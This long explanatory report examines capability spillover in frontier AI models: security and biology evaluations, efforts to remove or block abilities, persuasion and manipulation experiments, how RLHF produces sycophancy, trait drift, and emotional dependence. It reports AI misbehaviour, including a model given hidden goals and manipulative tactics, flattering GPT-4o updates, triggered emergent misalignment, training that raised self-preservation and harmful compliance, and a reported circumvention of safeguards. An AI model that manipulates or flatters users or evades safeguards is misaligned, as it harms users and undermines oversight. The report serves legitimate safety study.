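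The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately reply when the news agency AFP asked about this.

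The statement leaves out which methods are affected and how much the models did on their own, so outsiders cannot yet judge how capable the models are. But the companies found the weaknesses because they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release.

### Biology

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind. As a precaution, Anthropic treats both Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, and it says neither has crossed CB-2.

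On automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5:

| Test | Score Anthropic considers notable | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning laboratory work with viruses, task 1 | 0.80 | 0.802 | 0.77 |
| Planning laboratory work with viruses, task 2 | 0.80 | 0.872 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that passes a supplier's screening, out of 10 pathogens | 10 | 7 | 2 |

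Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on the virology questions and Sonnet 5 scored 0.45. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ most on the DNA test, but Anthropic doubts that the test's results predict real-world success, because scores vary with how the graders judge certain steps.

Two further tests are relevant to new weapons, though both use harmless material. In one, a model received measurements for a set of RNA sequences and had to predict the scores of others and design better ones. Anthropic compared the results with those of 57 skilled people who had done the same task. On average, Opus 5 did better than three-quarters of them at both predicting and designing, and its typical prediction score was higher than Mythos 5's. In the other test, models predicted whether modified versions of a virus would assemble correctly, and Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 under every condition. The sequences were unpublished,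 so the models could not have memorised the answers.

Anthropic judged Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 in biology, mainly because of one small experiment. A model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to a muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. In one run, it dropped the requirement to avoid the similar protein and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced nothing and stopped responding for the last eight hours. Both times, the model got stuck building elaborate checks of its own work.

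The experiment is weak evidence for ranking the two models, because it includes only one run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale. It does provide evidence that automated tests cannot, because each of those tests isolates a short, well-defined task. Anthropic did not run its more expensive trials with human experts on Opus 5, reasoning that Opus 5's capabilities did not exceed those of Mythos 5.

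The judgement on Opus 5 therefore depends on the judgement on Mythos 5, which Anthropic called much less clear than those on earlier models. In one exercise with Mythos 5, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could substitute for specialist knowledge on some tasks. However, all six teams had the model, so the exercise cannot show that the specialists would have won without it.

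Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold because of its weak original thinking and poor strategic judgement. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them. Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

Biology is a weaker case of spillover than security because Opus 5's ability in biology may be partly intended. Anthropic has said that it kept security tasks out of the model's training, but it has made no such claim about biology. It also publishes the model's scores on a range of life-science benchmarks, which suggests that it wants the model to do well on them.

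Opus 5's shortfall also reflects its working habits more than its knowledge of biology. It knew as much as Mythos 5 on short tasks, but on a long one it spent its time checking instead of designing. Anthropic expected that better prompts and harnesses could fix some of Mythos 5's faults, such as losing track of requirements over long sessions. If the same is true of Opus 5's checking loops, users could close much of the gap between the two models without further model training.

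## Attempts to keep one ability out of a capable model

A developer who wants a model to write good software, but not attacks on software, can remove text about such attacks before pretraining, leave the subject out of later training, train the model to be worse at it, or try to make the finished model forget it. The developer can also leave the ability alone and control who uses it. Controlling access has had by far the largest measured effect on the security skills of leading models, and users notice its drawbacks most.

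### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a proxy for this knowledge, they used a benchmark of harmless questions about the virology and laboratory methods such a person would need.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document with at least two blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". The second was a small classifier that read the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

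The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered the pretraining data with the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents. For the more specialised text used at the end of training, they tried the blocklist both with and without the classifier. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of this text, and adding the classifier reduced that to 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged text as harmless.

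The filtered models did far worse on the proxy questions and no worse on unrelated abilities. To test how long this gap would last, the team retrained the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models had already been trained on, so the test shows that recovery is slow rather than impossible.

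The filtered models could also still use dangerous facts in their context, for example in search results. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that developers need other safeguards as well.

The researchers expect the filtering method to work for other subjects, but they tested only biology, on small models answering single questions. Biology may be easier than other subjects because much of the danger lies in particular facts that a filter can recognise. Computer security depends more on reading code closely and finding its flaws, and it is hard to see how a developer could filter out that skill and still teach programming. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing biology from the general biology that remained.

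### Leaving the subject out of later training

Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on security tasks. The models therefore don't practice those tasks, but they keep whatever they learned about security in pretraining. Anthropic also says it filtered Opus 5's training data, but not whether this removed any text about security.

The policy needs no extra computing, and Opus 5 still set coding records under it. But the policy did not stop the skill from growing, since Opus 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at exploiting Firefox.

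Something similar happened in biology. Anthropic's Mythos-class models were better than sophisticated models built specifically for proteins at predicting whether modified versions of a virus would assemble, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them to do this. In this case, Anthropic was not trying to hold the ability back.

### Reducing the ability during training

Anthropic says that while training Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security abilities, meaning to hold them back more than its other abilities. It has not described what it did.

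The table compares Opus 4.7 with the models before and after it, all without safeguards. The Opus 4.6 figures come from thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, and most of the others come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description of it.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 74% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
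| Firefox, at least partial control | 22.8% | 35.2% or 45.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox, complete exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Anthropic has published two figures for Opus 4.7's partial control of Firefox, perhaps because it ran the test twice.

The CyberGym result is consistent with success. Opus 4.7 scored a point lower than Opus 4.6, although it was clearly better at software engineering and, as thezvi notes, sat almost exactly on the trend line of Anthropic's general capability index. Ordinary progress was enough to hide any damage to its coding. The Firefox results are less encouraging, because partial control rose by at least half on either figure. Complete exploits barely changed, but that compares only two successes in 250 attempts with three.

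Opus 4.8 then improved on every row, while its score on the general index rose only from 154.1 to 155.5. One explanation is that Anthropic's efforts had suppressed exploit writing in Opus 4.7, and the skill returned when those efforts stopped. Another is that exploit writing improves suddenly once a model is good enough at all the skills involved. The OSS-Fuzz test fits neither explanation well, because Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets and Opus 4.8 never got that far. Without a copy of Opus 4.7 trained in the ordinary way, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the experiment achieved.

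### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning is meant to remove a trained model's knowledge of a subject. The developer usually prepares two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain, and trains the model to change its behaviour on the first while keeping it the same on the second.

Circuit breaking, one of the methods that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, scrambles the network's internal activity on harmful text. It trains small sets of extra weights at several layers to push that activity in a direction unrelated to the original one, while leaving activity on harmless text unchanged. This takes much less computation than pretraining a new model on filtered data, and it prevented correct answers to the proxy questions about as well as filtering did.

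The difference is how long the effect lasts. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods of this kind. They quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning usually leaves the underlying ability intact and adds a thin "wrapper" over it, so further training on a task that uses the hidden ability quickly revives it.

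If that is right, spillover could also undo unlearning during the developer's own later training. For example, training a model to repair software might accidentally restore its ability to write exploits after the developer had removed it. This fragility matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. Only the developer can train a closed model, so unlearning may be good enough there if it is the last step of training.

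Each method also makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Circuit breaking helped against dangerous information supplied after training, which filtering cannot affect. However, no combination the team tried stopped every attack.

### One model in two forms

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, so Anthropic removed nothing from Fable 5, the public version. According to Anthropic, the checks on Fable 5 work in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a separate language model, and its verdict is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block them. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request, and the user gets a notice.

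On ExploitBench, the checks flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 of the 300 turns allowed. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 is no more useful for attacks than Opus 4.8. Similar checks cut Opus 4.8's CyberGym score from 78.8% to 1.0% and Opus 4.7's from 73.1% to 7.1%. Whatever Anthropic changed in Opus 4.7's training, the model scored only about a point below Opus 4.6 without the checks.

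The drawback of safeguards is that the ability remains in the model. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Someone who stole a model pretrained on filtered data would get much less of that ability.

### What blocking costs

At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's checks triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic has not published what share of the blocks were mistaken. The rate also depends on what people use the model for. Someone who writes letters with it may never be blocked, while a biologist would be blocked often, because most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

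The model's own caution blocks far fewer harmless requests. Through Anthropic's API and without these checks, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

Much of the overblocking is deliberate. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, which the checks should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or testing a company's defences by attacking them. Professionals do this every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways of confirming who is asking.
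- **Low-risk dual use**, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of this work as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests get through.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging and installing security updates, which Anthropic means to allow.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model and soon tightened its checks further. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on June 12, three days after Fable 5 and a second model were released, the US government imposed export controls on both because it had learned that Amazon researchers had got past some of the safeguards. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals but could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases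 but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same flaws, and the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

Vetted access restores some of the abilities that blocking removes. Security professionals can apply to have certain blocks lifted, and Anthropic planned a similar programme for biologists. Applying takes time, and small organisations and hobbyists may never do it.

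### Why Opus 5 may search source code

Anthropic changed the restrictions for Opus 5. The model may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write and edit, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable files that customers receive. Anthropic reasons that people who can fix a program usually have its source code, while someone searching a compiled program more often wants to attack someone else's software. It blocks searches of compiled programs even though it accepts that some people have innocent reasons for them. The model is also still not allowed to test a company's defences by attacking them.

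Mainly because of this change, Anthropic expected the security checks on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. If the Fable 5 rate were the full 5% of sessions, all of it from security checks, the Opus 5 rate would be about 0.75%.

The distinction is imperfect, because attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about a flaw, which is also the US government's long-standing position. That argument is weaker when an attacker finds the flaw first and tells nobody.

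The change is also in tension with the rule for Fable 5, which is supposed to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Opus 5 causes crashes in almost as many programs as Mythos 5 does, and anyone may use it to examine source code. The two policies are compatible under Anthropic's way of judging danger, which compares a model with what attackers already have. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it then would have been a serious danger, but every scanner detects it now. By this measure, each release lowers the danger assigned to the next one, even when the same company makes both.

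### Whether exploitation is a separate skill

All methods that change the model itself face the same difficulty, because exploiting a flaw takes skills that a good programming assistant also needs. The model has to read unfamiliar code, predict what a program will do with strange input, plan several steps ahead and test each one. If exploit writing consisted only of these skills, removing it would make the model a worse programmer.

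Finding software flaws seems to come almost entirely from general skill. Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 38.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets and Opus 5 in 79.4%, with no deliberate security training in between. The Mythos 5 card lists 61.5% for Opus 4.8, but that was its failure rate, according to Opus 4.8's own card.

The ability to exploit software flaws looks partly separate from general ability. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were less than three points apart on Anthropic's general index and less than five on CyberGym, yet Mythos Preview built complete Firefox exploits eight times as often. Writing exploits may need specialised knowledge, such as how a browser lays out its memory, that a developer can avoid reinforcing without much harm to the model's other work.

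General reliability could also explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, just as it could explain the office-trained model's gain on software problems. If a complete exploit took 20 equally hard steps, Opus 5's 52.4% success rate on Firefox would correspond to 96.8% reliability per step, and Mythos 5's 88.4% would correspond to 99.4%.

In either case, the separation did not last long. Three months after Mythos Preview, Opus 5, which had no deliberate security training, built complete exploits in about half of its attempts. Declining to teach the skill may therefore delay it by only about one model generation while the developer keeps improving the model's other abilities.

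## How assistants become persuasive and agreeable

Persuasion is harder to leave out of an assistant than exploit writing, which takes some specialised knowledge that a developer can decline to teach. An assistant that explains a tax rule clearly, anticipates the reader's doubts and backs its answer with evidence already does most of what a persuader does. Getting better at explaining and arguing can therefore make it more persuasive, even if nobody trains it to change minds.

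Unlike persuasiveness, agreeableness comes mainly from people's approval, which developers use as part of training. People tend to approve of answers that take their side. Persuasiveness is an ability and agreeableness is a tendency, so an assistant can have either without the other.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The study measured persuasion as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

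| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
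| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

For the third row, the team trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading model then drafted several replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small open model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little computing power could use the same method.

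The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference probably came from post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's major updates to GPT-4o focused on personality and helpfulness. If so, the extra persuasiveness was probably spillover, although nobody outside OpenAI can check what the training contained.

The models' persuasiveness seems to come mostly from facts. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Two techniques from persuasion research, recasting an argument in the listener's moral terms and drawing out the listener's own experiences, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Knowing the listener's background and initial opinion added little, so understanding the individual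 listener may matter less than knowing the subject. Other researchers have found larger gains from messages that match a person's psychological profile, but they defined personalisation differently.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The team used another model to fact-check the claims, validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers, and found that it rated 81% of all claims as accurate. The share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to rely on facts. For the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the team estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

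False claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly rather than the reason people changed their minds. One model was no more persuasive when told to use made-up information. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

### Models against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, the best of whom could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the same kind of test, the AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points relative to a non-political control chat.

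| Human persuaders | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |

The coaching let 43 debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

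The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally sent about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was exactly as persuasive as the debaters. People also rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. A developer could evidently make an assistant less persuasive by making it slower and briefer, but users would lose much of the information they came for.

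Making more claims may be more persuasive because each one persuades a little, because at least one is more likely to suit the listener, or because a long list looks like a strong case. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations. They did show that listeners are poor at spotting errors, as people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

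In a follow-up with 2,782 participants 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Someone who consults an assistant every day might have the effect renewed before it fades, but a short experiment cannot show whether this happens. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers by text, and human persuaders may do better face to face or with people they know.

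Changing someone's opinion does not always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour in a study using petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of facts are less effective at getting people to act. To test behaviour themselves, they had a model explain what a gift to Save the Children would achieve, then let people donate any part of a £1 bonus. The model raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a non-political chat, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

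### When models try to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example through guilt or false urgency. The Google DeepMind team tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. In one version, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

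The team counted manipulative tactics only on public policy. When the model's instructions called for manipulation, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one such tactic. When it had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, 8.8% still did.

The extra tactics usually made no difference. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but neither did better than the other. On investments, the manipulative version did better on one of four outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while casting doubt on the person's surroundings and disparaging other groups were associated with larger ones. These are only correlations, and the model may have tried guilt mostly on people who were already resisting.

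Health produced the weakest results. The version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences, and neither version had a detectable effect on what people did. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training made it repetitive on health, and that the cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing. Across all three subjects, the team found differences between the conditions on all six measures of belief but on only two of six measures of behaviour. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A low score on one subject in one country is therefore weak evidence of safety on other subjects or in other countries.

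Warnings may help if they reveal what the chatbot is trying to do. In a July 2026 experiment on 1,500 people in the UK, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect. But disclosing an intention to persuade requires someone to know about it, and an assistant that persuades people as a by-product of explaining things has no such intention to disclose.

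### How approval becomes agreement

To train a model on human approval, a developer asks raters which of two answers is better. Raters often cannot check a medical or legal claim, but they can see whether an answer agrees with the person asking. Sharma and colleagues analyzed Anthropic's data of this kind and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

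The developer then trains a reward model, which predicts the raters' choices by giving each answer a score. A common formula is:

chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 60% of the time. The reward model will then score the agreeing answer about 0.41 higher, because σ(0.41) is about 0.6, where σ is the logistic function, as in Epoch AI's index.

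RL then makes answers with high scores more likely. In the usual mathematical treatment, which penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, the effect is:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(strength × reward gap)

Strength is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. In this invented example, the model starts out agreeing half the time, so its odds of agreeing are 1. A strength of 1 raises the odds to 1.5, which means agreeing 60% of the time, like the raters. A strength of 5 raises them to about 7.6, or 88% of the time, so a mild preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the model.

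Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of comparison data can solve the problem, because a single choice between two answers cannot show whether the chosen answer was better or just more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) keeps the same comparison data but changes the training so that agreement with the user's stance cannot rise, while the model stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. This could work even if the criticism of comparison data is right, but a blanket limit on agreement could also make the model less likely to agree when the user is correct.

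### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

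A small change in the mix of training signals can have a large effect. In another invented example, the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 above the candid one. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training on the main signal alone with a strength of 5 would make it flatter users 18% of the time. Adding the two signals puts the flattering answer 0.2 ahead, and the model would flatter users 73% of the time.

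OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past chats, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. The user trial could not have caught the problem, because users liking the model was part of what had gone wrong. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch.

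### Why people return to a flattering assistant

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models from several companies affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all from cases where the forum had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

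The team then ran three experiments on 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than those who talked to a critical version. In another experiment, labelling the same reply as written by a human or by an AI made no significant difference to these effects.

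People preferred the version that affected their judgement in this way. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with two of the three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again for similar questions. They also called the sycophantic model objective about as often as the critical one, so many of them evidently did not notice the flattery.

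The comparison may exaggerate people's taste for flattery. In the live chat, the critical version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have been avoiding a harsh critic, so a fair-minded assistant might have done nearly as well as the flattering one. The study also measured people's stated intention to return after one session, which doesn't show whether they would keep coming back for weeks.

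If users have even a modest preference for sycophantic answers, a company that compares two versions of its assistant by how many users return would tend to choose the more sycophantic one, whether or not anyone at the company wants to flatter users.

### Training one trait changes others

Training a model to be more agreeable may also change traits that seem unrelated to agreeing. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 traits in three models, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation and caring about the user. The researchers strengthened one trait at a time through prompts, a few examples, supervised fine-tuning or RL, and another model scored the result on all 24. On average, the other traits changed by about a quarter as much as the target, which resembles capability spillover but in propensities.

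Sycophancy tended to vary together with narcissism, power-seeking, risk-seeking and claims of superintelligence. Agreeableness belonged to a different group of traits, which included caring about users and animals. If this pattern holds in larger models, a developer could make an assistant kinder without making it flatter people.

Some of the changes had little to do with the trait being trained. The researchers define drift as the average change in a trait when the training aims at other traits. If training a model to be honest, to take risks or to love animals always makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, the best guess is that training it on a fourth trait will do the same. After supervised fine-tuning, guesses based on drift had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the measured changes. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions, based on descriptions of the experiment, had a correlation of about 0.35.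 The best predictor was the result of running the same training on other models, at 0.71.

For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, drift pointed strongly back towards its base model, the version before post-training. Even fine-tuning on examples that targeted no trait made it refuse slightly fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. Further training of any kind may therefore undo some of the behaviour a developer has trained into an assistant.

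Teaching models seemingly harmless traits can also give them worrying ones. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations. Training them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

After supervised fine-tuning, the effect of training one trait on another had a correlation of only 0.18 with the reverse effect, compared with 0.56 after RL. A developer who trained a test model to be power-seeking and saw which harmless traits rose with it therefore couldn't reliably tell which traits to avoid training in the real assistant. The method would work better after RL but would still often be wrong. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and their example answers may have shown several traits at once, so some of the apparent spillover may come from the examples themselves.

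Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow training affecting a model's behaviour more broadly. As Hunter and colleagues describe it, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. When the training examples contained insecure code only after a particular trigger, the bad behaviour also appeared only after the trigger, so a test without it would have missed the problem. Other teams reduced the effect by explicitly requesting insecure code in the training prompts. One explanation is that the model can then treat writing bad code as following instructions, so training is less likely to change its character.

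### Running an influence campaign

A model that can win an argument, or that has picked up bad tendencies, may still be unable to run an influence operation. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run one in a simulation of several social media platforms. The model had to run a campaign lasting several weeks, obtaining accounts and phone numbers, writing posts, reading replies and coping with bans. It tried to discourage people from voting for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions between social groups in the other. Anthropic used versions of its models that had less training to refuse harmful requests, ran each scenario eight times at the hardest level and reported the median score out of 32.

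| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run an operation by itself and would need substantial human direction for many steps. This conclusion depends on Anthropic's judgement of what a real campaign requires, because the scores alone do not establish it: 26 out of 32 (81%) is a high score. The normal, fully trained version of Opus 5 refused the tasks.

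The simulation tested whether a model could manage a campaign, but not whether its posts would change anyone's mind. The persuasion experiments did test whether a model could change minds, but the researchers recruited and paid the listeners, so the model didn't have to manage a campaign. Someone running a real campaign could handle the accounts and planning, where the model is weak, while the model talked to people. Refusals are the main obstacle to this, but they offer little protection with open-weight models.

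## How emotional dependence grows

People may come to feel they need an assistant they find warm and agreeable. One common explanation is a cycle. Someone feels better after talking to a chatbot, so they come back, tell it more about themselves, and become attached to it. They then spend less time with other people, which makes them lonelier and gives them another reason to talk to the chatbot.

Some of these steps have much better evidence than others. Experiments show that chatbots can briefly comfort people and that warmer chatbots produce more attachment. One large trial found that daily personal chats reduce time with other people. The evidence for the last step, in which loneliness leads people back to the chatbot, comes from observational studies. The trials described below lasted four weeks at most, which is too short to show the whole cycle.

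### Short-term comfort

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran several experiments with different kinds of chatbots. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, talking for 15 minutes to a helpful, empathetic and upbeat bot made people feel significantly less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did. A helpful bot without the empathy had a small effect, and a useless one had none. People who had such a chat with the empathetic bot every day for a week also felt less lonely.

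In a less encouraging trial, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal entry each day (beSpacific, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). Loneliness fell among students who texted a person but not among those who texted Sam (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). This is compatible with the earlier result if chatting with a bot relieves loneliness for an hour or so without changing how lonely someone is overall.

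Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Older people who live alone may benefit more than students, who have plenty of possible friends nearby. But Osmonbekov mentions no control group, so the participants' loneliness could have declined for other reasons.

### Liking less and wanting more

Fading comfort would matter little if people lost interest in the AI equally fast. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and sharing confidences. Adding this pattern while the model wrote made it warmer, and subtracting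 it made it colder. They made five versions, from very cold to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points out of 100.

| What people reported | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
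| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

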